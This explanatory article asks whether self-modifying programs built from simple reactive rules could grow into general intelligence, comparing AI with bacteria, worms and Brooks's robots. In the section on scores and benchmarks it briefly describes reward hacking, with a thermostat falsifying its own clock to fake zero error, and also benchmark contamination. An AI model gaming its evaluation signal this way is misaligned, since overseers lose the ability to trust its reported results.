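# Self-modifying programs and whether simple reactive rules can grow into general intelligence

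## What reactive, learning and self-modifying programs are

In artificial intelligence research, a self-modifying program is one that makes lasting changes to its own rules, code, learned numbers or way of learning. Most programs make no such changes. A reactive program turns each input into an action using rules that a programmer wrote once. A learning program adjusts some of its own numbers as it gains experience, but it does so by a fixed procedure. A much smaller group of programs can also change that procedure, which has raised hopes that a program that starts out simple might improve itself until it has broad, general abilities.

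The British statistician I. J. Good gave this hope its best-known form in 1965. He argued that since clever people design machines, a machine cleverer than any person would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, opens with the second quotation. Good's argument begins with a machine that is already cleverer than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a program that could grow to that point because it can change its own architecture as well as learn new content. Good offered no algorithm, and his argument leaves open whether something as simple as a list of reactive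 rules could serve as the seed.

### Reactive rules

A thermostat is about the simplest reactive system there is. If the room is below 19 °C, it switches the heater on; if the room is above 21 °C, it switches the heater off. A small wheeled robot can run on a list that is hardly longer:

1. If the bumper touches something, back up and turn left.
2. If the battery is low, drive towards the charger's light.
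3. Otherwise, drive forward.

When two conditions hold at once, the higher rule wins. A robot like this can wander around a living room for hours without trouble.

Suppose a reactive robot backs up and turns left whenever it bumps into something. If it drives into a gap between a sofa and a wall where this always brings it back to the same spot, it will do exactly the same thing on the thousandth bump as on the first. Its behavior can be written as action = f(input), where f never changes. Because f depends only on the current input, the results of earlier turns can't affect what the robot does next.

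If the robot turns by a random amount, it will get out sooner or later, but it is just as likely to get stuck tomorrow. A programmer could add a counter and a fourth rule ("after five bumps in a minute, turn right"), which gives the robot a little memory and works because the programmer foresaw the trap. No fixed list of rules like this lets the robot discover for itself that left turns go badly here and stop making them.

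### Learning as a change to a number

The thermostat's job is harder if the room must be warm by 7 a.m., because it then has to decide when to start heating. It predicts the time needed with the formula minutes = w × degrees, where w is a weight, a number that experience can adjust. If w starts at 10 and the room is 3 degrees too cold one morning, the thermostat predicts 30 minutes, but the heating takes 45.

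To learn from this, the thermostat needs a measure of how wrong it was. A common choice is half the squared error, ½(predicted − actual)². The gradient is the slope of that measure as w changes, and here it equals the error times the number of degrees: (30 − 45) × 3 = −45. The update rule is

w ← w − η · (gradient)

where η (the Greek letter eta) sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, the new weight is 10 − 0.05 × (−45) = 12.25. On the next morning that is 3 degrees too cold the prediction is 36.75 minutes, which is still short but much closer. If the heating takes 45 minutes again, w moves to about 13.5, and it goes on creeping towards 15, where the error vanishes. The step size matters a good deal. With η = 0.3 the weight would leap to 23.5 and the prediction to 70.5 minutes, a bigger miss than before, and each further step would make things worse.

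Training a neural network applies this kind of step to many weights at once, billions in a large language model. Ren and colleagues trace the principle to the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 and Gauss in 1809, and to how Gauss predicted where astronomers would find the lost dwarf planet Ceres by fitting a few noisy sightings.

So the thermostat can now respond differently to the same input after a bad outcome, which the robot could not. But its formula includes only degrees, not wind. If the room warms slowly on windy nights, w will drift up after a windy night and back down after calm ones, and the thermostat will never learn to link the slow warming to the wind. It also cannot revise η, the squared error or the update rule. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of the field's history. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 (an early neural network)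 and Samuel's checkers program of 1959 both improved with practice, but their learning algorithms stayed fixed, so Ren and colleagues class them as learning systems rather than self-improving ones.

### Four things a program can change

Today's AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, have more parts than the thermostat. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of a language model and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and control logic. A lasting change can be made to the weights or to any part of the scaffold, and where it is made matters a great deal.

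The lightest change is to stored memory. A coding assistant writes "the tests in this project need the database running" into a file and reads the file the next day. The survey counts memory as one part of the scaffold, but adding a note is a far smaller matter than rewriting the code that decides when to read notes. (A conversation that the system discards when it ends does not count at all, because nothing lasts.)

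A change to the weights goes deeper. A spam filter shifts its weights a little each time someone marks a message as junk. Nobody can open a file and find the lesson, because it is spread over many weights that also affect other decisions. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that deeper changes in general influence more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse.

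A change to the scaffold does not alter the model's weights. For example, an agent might edit its own control logic so that it always runs the tests before it submits code. Such edits can matter quite a lot, judging by a case in which people made them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results on a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The company let its model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, without changing the model itself, and the score tripled. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, the model finished all six levels.

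The last target is the improver, the part of a system that proposes and makes the changes. For example, an agent that revises its instructions after every failure might rewrite its revising routine to wait for three similar failures first. This changes how all later revisions are made. The thermostat's equivalent would be a routine that tunes η. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at producing further gains. Changing the improver is the most obvious way to achieve this, but better weights or a better scaffold can also help if the improver runs on them.

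Researchers have mostly worked on lighter changes than retraining the model. Zhou and colleagues sorted 108 methods for coding agents by their main target and found that 51 changed memory, skills, tools or other working material, 43 changed the control code and workflow, and only 14 changed the weights. They also distinguish an agent's changes to itself from its changes to other programs, which are easy to confuse because coding agents produce code and consist largely of code. An agent that repairs a bug in a customer's program has modified itself only if it keeps something that will alter how it handles the next job.

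Programmers have long used "self-modifying code" in a different sense, to mean a program that overwrites its own machine instructions while it runs, usually to save time or memory. IBM's SSEC computer could do this in January 1948. On IBM's later mainframes, a typical trick was to begin a routine with an instruction that does nothing. The first pass opened a data file and changed that instruction into a jump, so every later pass skipped the opening step without having to check whether the file was open. The Linux kernel still patches itself at start-up to suit the processor it finds. In these cases the programmer worked out the alternatives beforehand, and the program does the same job faster without learning anything. A neural network, by contrast, can change its behaviour completely without altering any instructions, because its weights are data.

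### Scores, benchmarks and held-out tests

A program that can change itself can also make itself worse, so there must be a way to decide which changes to keep. Zhou and colleagues describe this process in two steps. First, the improver uses the current agent and its recent experience to propose a new version. Then the new version replaces the current one only if it passes a check. The check relies on an evaluation signal, which may be a score, a set of software tests, survival (for programs that copy themselves and compete for space) or a mathematical proof, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003.

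A program can score well on any such signal without doing what its designers wanted. If the learning thermostat could also write to its own clock, it could record every warm-up as taking exactly the predicted time and reach zero error in a freezing room. Researchers call this reward hacking. Changes that don't exploit the signal can also fail to help. Zhou and colleagues describe CTIM-Rover, which gave an existing bug-fixing agent a memory of past repairs and did no better than the agent without it, probably because the remembered cases were a distraction.

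Researchers mostly measure abilities with benchmarks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) describes a benchmark as a fixed set of test inputs with known right answers, the same for every system and easy to run repeatedly. However, a system can fit the test and nothing else. A held-out test addresses this by using tasks that played no part in building, training or selecting the system. For example, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one puzzle game with a scaffold that people had built by hand for that game, but 0% on a game it had not seen before.

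Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can generate millions of similar tasks, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions until little in the hidden set is new. The foundation believes something like this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or design. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

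A milder version of this may explain a result in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, where the previous record was 7.8%, but only tied with its rivals on a private collection of puzzle games. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. This is a reason to trust the private result more, though it doesn't prove that the company trained for the test.

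The comparison needs one more control for self-modifying systems, because an agent that has spent a week changing itself has also had a week of extra attempts and computing time. Zhou and colleagues therefore call for measuring the average difference in score between the changed agent and a frozen copy of the old one, on held-out tasks and with the same budget for both. Many impressive-looking gains have not been tested this way.

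### Two meanings of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including mathematics, visual processing and speed, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Models have improved enormously since these 2025 results, but the results are still useful because both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what is new. Lasting self-modification would supply roughly this ability.

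Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the outset and how much experience it needed. He thinks that counting skills measures the wrong thing, because engineers can reach any level of skill at a task with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and so must have some general ability to learn, but a chess program may have none, since the intelligence may have been its programmers'. ARC-AGI-3 measures part of this efficiency by comparing how many moves a person and a machine need to finish a level that is new to them. It squares the ratio, so a machine that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1%.

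A system can easily meet one definition and fail the other. A library of ten thousand separate programs, one for each task that an educated adult can do, would have great breadth but couldn't do any task outside that set. Another program might master any new grid puzzle in a few moves but be unable to read, hear or add. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about robots, arguing that knowing many set routines is little evidence that a robot can adapt, and that learning one kind of task quickly is little evidence of broad abilities.

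The second half of that warning became relevant in practice in 2026. In March, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that later in the year, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The scaffold also mattered here: at the same effort setting, the model scored 62.7% with a minimal scaffold and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor had reached 100% by December. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but not AGI, since the games have closed-ended goals and rules that always work the same way. The benchmark also differs from Chollet's definition because it counts moves in the new game but leaves out the vast experience used to train the model, which can itself be a source of skill.

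Both definitions have been criticized. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance-based definitions can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while definitions based on learning efficiency may measure only skill at one class of puzzle. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both because they use human cognition as the standard, and it argues that human cognition is not general. Still, the two definitions fit together reasonably well for a program that begins with a handful of rules, since it would have to become broadly capable and efficient learning is the most likely way for it to do so.

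### Five questions for any such system

The same five questions apply to an amoeba, a robot or a coding agent. They have short answers for the thermostat that learns when to start heating.

- What changes? One number, w.
- What judges the change? The squared gap between the predicted and the actual minutes.
- What stays fixed? The formula, the step size, the update rule and the choice of what to measure.
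- How broad are the resulting abilities? It can time the heating of one room.
- Where did progress stop? Near w = 15. The errors that remain come from wind and open doors, for which the formula has no slot, and more practice will not remove them.

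## The comparison of AI with amoebas, insects and other simple organisms

The thermostat stops improving once w is right, but life went from single cells to people, so simple organisms are a natural comparison for early AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known such comparison. At the CogX Festival in London on 12 September 2023, he likened the AI of the day to an amoeba that "could become a T. rex within 10 or 20 years" (Taylor, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, 2023). He argued that people adapt well but slowly, and that AI may develop too fast for them. Harari was still calling ChatGPT an amoeba in the Big Think podcast episode *Yuval Noah Harari* (2025).

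Harari said that amoebas took "hundreds of thousands of years" to become dinosaurs, which is far too short. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, puts the origin of animals from single-celled ancestors at 700 million to a billion years ago, and dinosaurs appeared only about 230 million years ago. The longer timescale sharpens the contrast in speed with AI, but Harari's remark is a forecast that gives no mechanism. Dinosaurs arose through mutation and natural selection over an enormous number of generations, not because an amoeba modified itself.

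The physicist Michio Kaku compared robots to insects much earlier. In a video that Big Think recorded in September 2010, he said that the most advanced robots had the wisdom of a "lobotomized, mentally challenged cockroach". He said they took about six hours to cross a room and detected lines and circles without recognising chairs and tables. Kaku was answering a viewer who had asked whether quantum computers would make self-aware AI more likely, and he argued that AI needed a new computing architecture and that silicon chips might soon stop improving. Most of the progress since then has instead come from neural networks running on silicon. A later Big Think article reused the cockroach line to support a ranking that put every living animal above every AI.

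In *From So Simple a Beginning*, the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt (2022) compared AI systems to evolved species that each fill a niche. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and its Watson won a television quiz, but neither skill carried over easily to other work. Watson's move into medicine produced assistants for routine tasks rather than a physician. Shadbolt saw no barrier in principle to general intelligence but thought it unlikely to arrive soon. His comparison with narrow species no longer fits AI well, since a single language model now writes, programs and does mathematics. He also argued that intelligence does not fit on one linear scale, because a system can excel in one area and have little or no ability in another, and this point has held up better.

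### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, is simpler than an amoeba, and biologists know in great detail how it steers. It swims in a straight run for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up pointing in a new direction. Its whip-like flagella turn counterclockwise during a run and briefly reverse to cause a tumble.

The cell cannot simply head for food. It is too small to detect a difference in concentration between its front and its back, as *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* explains, so it has to compare the present with the recent past. Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, set out the mechanism, which biologists call chemotaxis:

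1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind an attractive chemical, and this makes them less active.
2. The less active receptors slow down an enzyme, CheA, which normally attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate attached is the signal to tumble. With less of it around, the cell tumbles less and the run goes on for longer.
4. Meanwhile another enzyme, CheR, slowly adds small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors. The tags make the receptors more active again, so tumbling returns to its usual rate. When the concentration falls, the enzyme CheB takes tags off.

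The methyl tags are the cell's memory, because their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. Suppose a cell has been at a concentration of 100 units for some time and swims to where the concentration is 110. The receptors have too few tags for this level, so the cell tumbles less and keeps swimming. If it stays at 110, the tags catch up and normal tumbling resumes. If it then drifts back to 100, it tumbles more than usual, even though it tumbled normally at 100 before.

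A purely reactive robot could not do this because its behaviour depends only on its current input, or action = f(input). The bacterium's behaviour is action = f(input, m), where m is the state of the tags. Over a wide range of concentrations, the cell also responds to the percentage change rather than the absolute change, so a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

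Krembel and colleagues tested how much the tags matter by building 16 versions of one receptor, with its four tagging sites intact or disabled in every combination. With all four sites intact, cells responded to changes across a nearly 10,000-fold range of concentrations. Each disabled site narrowed the range about tenfold on average. On soft gel with more attractant on one side, cells with intact receptors spread about twice as far towards that side as away from it, while cells with no working sites spread equally both ways. Disabling the sites also made the receptors less sensitive, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of memory.

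The cell's memory still falls far short of learning, because a bacterium does not get better at climbing gradients with practice. Changes to the tags last only seconds or minutes, and nothing in the circuit measures whether the last run turned out well. The circuit stays fixed for the cell's lifetime, and only mutation and natural selection improve it. It allows the cell to move towards some chemicals and away from others.

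### What a worm with 302 neurons can learn

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 959 cells, including 302 neurons, and experience can have longer-lasting effects on it. The worms naturally avoid the smell of the chemical 1-nonanol and are drawn to the taste of potassium chloride, a salt. In *Appetitive Olfactory Learning and Long-Term Associative Memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Nishijima and Maruyama (2017) presented the two together and found that the worms learned to associate them, whether the training sessions ran back to back or had ten-minute breaks between them.

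Other experiments more closely resemble problems a worm might meet in the soil. Worms that encounter a particular salt level while starving later avoid that level, according to *Transcription Factors That Control Behavior*. *Microfluidic Approaches for Manipulating, Imaging, and Screening C. elegans* describes an eight-armed maze in which researchers offered worms a choice of bacteria. Within a few hours of exposure to a harmful strain, the worms had learned to avoid its smell. Worms can also associate a memory with a setting. They gradually stop reacting to repeated taps, and *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* reports that they remember this better an hour later if a chemical cue from the training is present.

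Most of this is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with a bell and food. Godfrey-Smith shows how it can work with only three neurons. Suppose neuron A fires at food and always triggers neuron C, which starts feeding. Neuron B fires at a smell and has only a weak link to C. If the smell and the food repeatedly occur together, B and C will repeatedly fire together. If firing together strengthens their link, B will eventually trigger C without food.

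Trial-and-error learning requires more than classical conditioning, because the result of an action has to change what the animal does next time. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a lever that releases food. An animal capable only of classical conditioning could learn that a lever press predicts food, but that would give it no reason to press the lever again. The surveys that Godfrey-Smith consulted do not report trial-and-error learning in *C. elegans*, although its avoidance of food that made it sick is a borderline case. Some specialists doubt that experiments can separate the two kinds of learning cleanly.

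Insects can do a good deal more, so "cockroach level" is a higher rating than it sounds. Bees, whose brains take up about a cubic millimetre, learn by trial and error. In experiments that Godfrey-Smith cites, bees trained to choose the larger of two shapes went on to choose the larger of two new ones, even when the smaller looked more like the shape they had been rewarded for choosing.

Yet the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Nautilus that the vast majority of the behaviour of bees, flies and roaches comes from their genomes rather than from learning. One of his students, Nikhil Bhattasali, tested whether innate wiring could help an AI by giving it a network modelled on about two dozen neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The AI took much less time to learn to swim with this network than without it. An animal's rules may look simple, but they were selected over a very long period of evolution,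 and a programmer who writes three rules for a robot has no such history to draw on.

### Why no single ladder ranks them

A deployed language model, meaning one that has finished training and is in public use, has a very different profile from either organism.

| | *E. coli* | *C. elegans* | Deployed language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | None through chemotaxis; the tags reset within minutes | Links smells and tastes with food, hunger or illness | Usually none in the weights; the scaffold may keep notes |
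| Self-maintenance | Feeds, repairs and copies itself | Feeds, repairs itself and reproduces | None; people and data centres keep it running |
| Own goals | Inborn tendencies that serve survival | Inborn tendencies that hunger and experience can alter | Tendencies from training, plus users' instructions |
| Planning | None | None shown | Can compare options in words before acting |
| Range of tasks | Finding food, avoiding harm | Finding food and mates, avoiding harm | Writing, programming, mathematics and much else |

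The model has a much wider range of abilities than the worm and can plan, which the worm apparently can't. But the worm may learn more from its own experience. When a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction usually stays in the text of that conversation unless the scaffold saves it. A worm that encounters harmful bacteria in the morning behaves differently in the afternoon, without needing an external system to save what it learned.

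How the model's learning compares with an animal's depends on whether its training counts as part of its life. If it does, the model has learned more than any animal. If training is more like the evolution that produced the worm's wiring, the model starts with a great deal of knowledge and learns little afterwards. In either case, it has no sensible place on a single scale from amoeba to human.

### Dennett's four kinds of creature

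The philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme is more useful here because it sorts creatures into four kinds by how they come up with possible actions and test them. Dennett developed it in two books from the 1990s, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Kinds of Minds*. The robot that kept turning left into the gap behind the sofa could escape in four ways, one for each kind of creature.

- Darwinian creatures improve only through mutation and natural selection. A factory could build a hundred robots with slightly different rules and copy the ones that didn't get stuck.
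- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also repeat actions that have worked. After enough bad left turns, the robot would start turning right.
- Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, try actions out in an internal model first. The robot would work out that a left turn leads back to the sofa and wouldn't make it.
- Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, use tools that others have made, including language and mathematics. The robot would download a map of the living room from another robot.

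Dennett pictured the four kinds as storeys of a tower. Winfield (2007), in *Walterian creatures*, explains that each storey is smaller than the one beneath it, so Skinnerian creatures are a subset of Darwinian creatures. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls the four kinds "deliberately oversimplified" and concedes that he had said too little about how evolution got from one to the next. He also describes intermediate cases, such as a rat that falls ill after one meal and then avoids that taste. The rat learns faster than plain trial and error would allow, but a misleading smell easily fools it because it has no real model of what made it ill.

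Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower's order is right for the lower storeys but not for the higher ones. He adds a storey for "Humean" creatures, which can learn by classical conditioning, and the worm belongs there. As far as the surveys show, every animal that learns by trial and error can also learn this way, while many animals can learn only by classical conditioning. The higher abilities seem to arise in various orders. Social learning, for instance, is more widespread than planning, so it cannot be a storey built on planning.

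Understanding causes may be another separate ability. If wind shakes a branch and fruit falls, an animal could learn to expect fruit when it feels wind. A cleverer animal would see that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box that could be solved with this kind of insight. Two-year-old children solved it that way, but the crows did not, although they could still learn by repeating whatever had brought them food.

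A deployed language model fits Dennett's tower poorly. It has language, the most important Gregorian tool, and can test a plan in words before acting, but it largely lacks the Skinnerian level because success or failure in use normally doesn't change its weights. Dennett's scheme therefore works better as a list of abilities than as a sequence of levels. The list is demanding for a program that starts with a few reactive rules, which would have to keep what works, predict what will work, and use what others have found out.

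### Can an algorithm find new uses for things?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can gain everything on such a list. Their argument is based on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer to a creature with goals, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. They hold that general intelligence requires a creature to notice affordances that nobody pointed out to it.

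Their main example is an engine block. It drives a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a rack for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, and one use cannot be deduced from another, so knowing that the block can hold down paper is no help in working out that it can crack coconuts. An algorithm, they argue, works by deduction from the categories and relations that its programmers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these in a huge number of ways, like LEGO bricks, but cannot go beyond them, and they therefore conclude that algorithms "cannot jury-rig".

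They argue that a robot body would not help. A robot trying to open a coconut might bump into the engine block and detect that it is hard and sharp, and also that it slides to the left. The robot would have no way to tell that the first discovery is more useful than the second, and it would get no sign of progress until the nut cracked, so it would have to rely on luck.

The other half of the argument concerns goals. Organisms constantly rebuild the parts that keep them alive, so some things are good or bad for them. Roli and colleagues argue that nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so it has no basis for telling which features of the world matter. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

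The weakest step is from "nobody can list all the uses" to "no algorithm can find a new one". Nobody can list every English sentence either, yet a short program with a grammar and a dictionary can produce sentences that no one has written before. To prove that no algorithm can do a task, one has to define the task precisely and show that every algorithm fails at it, as Alan Turing did for deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Roli and colleagues do not do this for engine blocks. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) finds a similar gap in another impossibility argument, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith. He thinks it establishes a practical limit of current mathematics, not a logical one.

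Roli and colleagues would answer that such sentences are only new combinations. But a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also combines known facts, that the block has hard corners and that shells break. If that counts as discovery in a person, we need a further reason to discount it in a machine. They do say that deep learning gets its categories from its training data and its measure of success from its designers, but a child also gets many of its categories from its parents, and its senses from its genes.

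*How Organisms Come to Know the World* offers weaker evidence about organisms than its conclusion needs. It suggests that even bacteria must be able to exploit new opportunities, though probably in a much more limited way. But the best-understood behaviour of a bacterium is chemotaxis, and researchers have reproduced its logic in software, for example in *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. The paper also cites the tool-using skill of New Caledonian crows, but the same species missed the shortcut in Taylor's puzzle box. Finally, it denies that an AI's actions come from its own internal history. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its weights, plus whatever is in its current conversation. A bacterium stores much less history, in a few methyl tags.

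Results from 2026 are strong evidence against the claim about discovery. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, which required it to work out what the objects do and what the goal is. Roli and colleagues also hold that mathematicians discover proofs through insights that are not algorithmic. But in October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely efficient programs can approximate the best solution to a puzzle. "The Mathocalypse" by Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. If that construction only rearranges existing ideas, then so does much of human mathematics.

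These successes do little to refute the claim about goals, because people built the games and chose the conjecture. The latest defence of the biological view rests on this side of the argument. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) accept that computers can simulate particular aspects of living things, but maintain that no algorithm fully captures how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. That could be true without limiting what an AI can do, because a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess, even though a simulated stomach digests no food.

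Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Roli and colleagues count the ability to set one's own goals as part of general intelligence, while Hendrycks defines it by broad skills and Chollet by efficient learning, regardless of who chose the task. Roli and colleagues do accept that algorithms may reach "quite impressive and general abilities".

Their point about goals still matters for self-modifying programs, since a person usually supplies the evaluation signal. But *E. coli* did not choose its signal either, and swims towards food because ancestors that did so left more descendants.

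## Rodney Brooks's reactive robots and whether the approach could scale

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began writing by hand the kind of simple reactive rules that *Escherichia coli* evolved. He started with robots about as capable as insects, added abilities one at a time, and expected the same method to lead to human-level intelligence. Some colleagues suspected him of deliberately overstating his case. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) replied that he meant it, and that the approach could "be extended to cover the whole story".

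Earlier robots such as Shakey, which the Californian institute SRI built in the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then drove. Shakey spent most of its computing time on perception and model-building, so it was very slow, and it needed a specially prepared room in which almost nothing moved. The Stanford Cart, a similar machine, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun. Brooks's robots had no such model and instead checked their sensors many times a second, on the principle that the world is "its own best model".

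### How the layers work

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Its building block is a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a short list of states and has rules for moving between them. A turnstile, for example, unlocks when someone inserts a coin and locks again when someone pushes through. Brooks gave each machine some timers and a few slots for storing numbers. When a message arrives or a timer runs out, the machine can change state or send a message of its own. The messages are small numbers whose only meaning comes from how the sending and receiving machines use them.

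A layer is a group of these machines that connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes the three layers of Allen, his first robot of this kind:

1. **Avoid.** Every sonar echo counts as a push away from the object, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. If the total push is strong enough, the robot moves in that direction. A separate reflex stops the robot when it is driving forward and something is right in front of it.
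2. **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random heading, adds the pushes from obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the avoid layer's own output.
3. **Explore.** This layer looks for a distant place with the sonar and replaces the random heading with one that leads there. It uses measurements of the robot's travel to check whether the robot is getting any closer.

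With only the avoid layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. Adding the wander layer left that behaviour in place.

Brooks calls the replacement of a message "suppression." A wire from the higher layer taps into a wire of the lower layer. A message on the tap blocks the lower layer's messages and takes their place, and the receiving machine treats it as if it had come from the usual source. The block lasts two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control.

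Suppose the explore layer picks a doorway to the north while the wander layer picks east. Both headings go to the same wire, the explore layer's message blocks the other one, and Allen drives north. Then a person appears to the north-east. Let the heading have a strength of 1 and the push away from the person a strength of 1/d², where d is the distance in metres. With the person 2 metres away, the push is 0.25, and adding it to the heading turns Allen about 12° to the left. At 1 metre, the push is as strong as the heading, and Allen turns 67.5° to the left and drives mostly west. When the person leaves, the push fades and Allen turns back towards the doorway.

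The designer gave exploring priority over wandering in the wiring, so the program never compares the two. This makes Allen fast and hard to break. If the explore layer failed, the wander layer would regain control of the wire almost at once, and the robot would still keep clear of people. But the robot can't change the order if it turns out to be a bad one.

Brooks's group wrote a three-layer program for two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, that was small enough to fit on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer steered a car towards moving objects and another kept it from hitting them, so the car followed people at a short distance, although the program had no rule for doing so.

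### What Genghis and Herbert could do

Genghis was a six-legged walking robot with 12 motors and 20 sensors. Its controller had 57 state machines, none of which held a plan for walking. When a leg lifted, its own machines swung it forward and down. The forward swing made all the other legs move back a little, and since those legs were touching the floor, the body moved forward. Later layers dealt with rough ground. For example, without changing the basic walking routine, the programmers let signals from a pair of whiskers interrupt a leg's motor so that Genghis could climb over a pile of phone books.

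Herbert's task was more ambitious. The robot had to wander around the MIT offices, find a soda can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser scanner for spotting cans, and an arm. Its designers allowed it no memory longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules could not send each other messages.

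Herbert's modules coordinated by sensing the results of each other's actions. The can-finding module drove the robot until the arm was in front of the can, without signalling to the arm that a can was there. The arm's module monitored the wheels and started to move the arm when they stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. To get home, Herbert used rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for an open hand and another for a hand holding a can. The designers chose the two sets so that the second would retrace the route of the first.

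Brooks reports that Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours. It did the whole task from start to finish in one final demonstration. Its chips worked loose about every 15 minutes, which probably made full runs harder. Onlookers thought Herbert was planning paths and making maps, but it was doing neither. Much of the intelligence they saw had gone into the design of its return rules. The demonstration is therefore as much a reason not to over-interpret robots as it is evidence for reactive ones.

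Genghis learned to coordinate its legs in an experiment by Pattie Maes and Brooks. It started with the separate leg movements but not their timing. A switch on its belly gave negative feedback when the body touched the floor, and each leg's machines adjusted the conditions under which they acted. After about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two, the flailing turned into the gait that insects use to walk, with three legs on the ground while the other three swing. Learning changed the timing, but the movements, the learning rule and the switch stayed fixed. Progress ended with a good gait because practice could not add a new movement to the set.

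Brooks listed four things that a reactive robot might learn: a map of its surroundings, the quirks of its own sensors and motors, how its behaviours should interact, and entirely new behaviours. His group had demonstrated the first three but not the fourth, which matters most for a program that is supposed to grow. An attempt to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution failed, so people wrote every layer. Brooks called this process a "crude analogy" to evolution, with debugging added.

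Layers also get harder to write as their number grows. Three layers form three pairs that could interfere with each other, while 30 layers form 435. Brooks acknowledged that the interactions became more complex, and his group added ways to switch whole sets of machines on and off, including a system of artificial hormones modelled on the lobster's. He wrote that nobody could yet say that either his approach or symbolic AI could scale to arbitrary complexity.

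### The argument from evolution

Brooks based his optimism mainly on the history of life. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates to 550 million years ago, insects to 450 million years ago and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Brooks argued that nearly all of evolutionary time went into developing movement and sensing, so these must be the hard part, and that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

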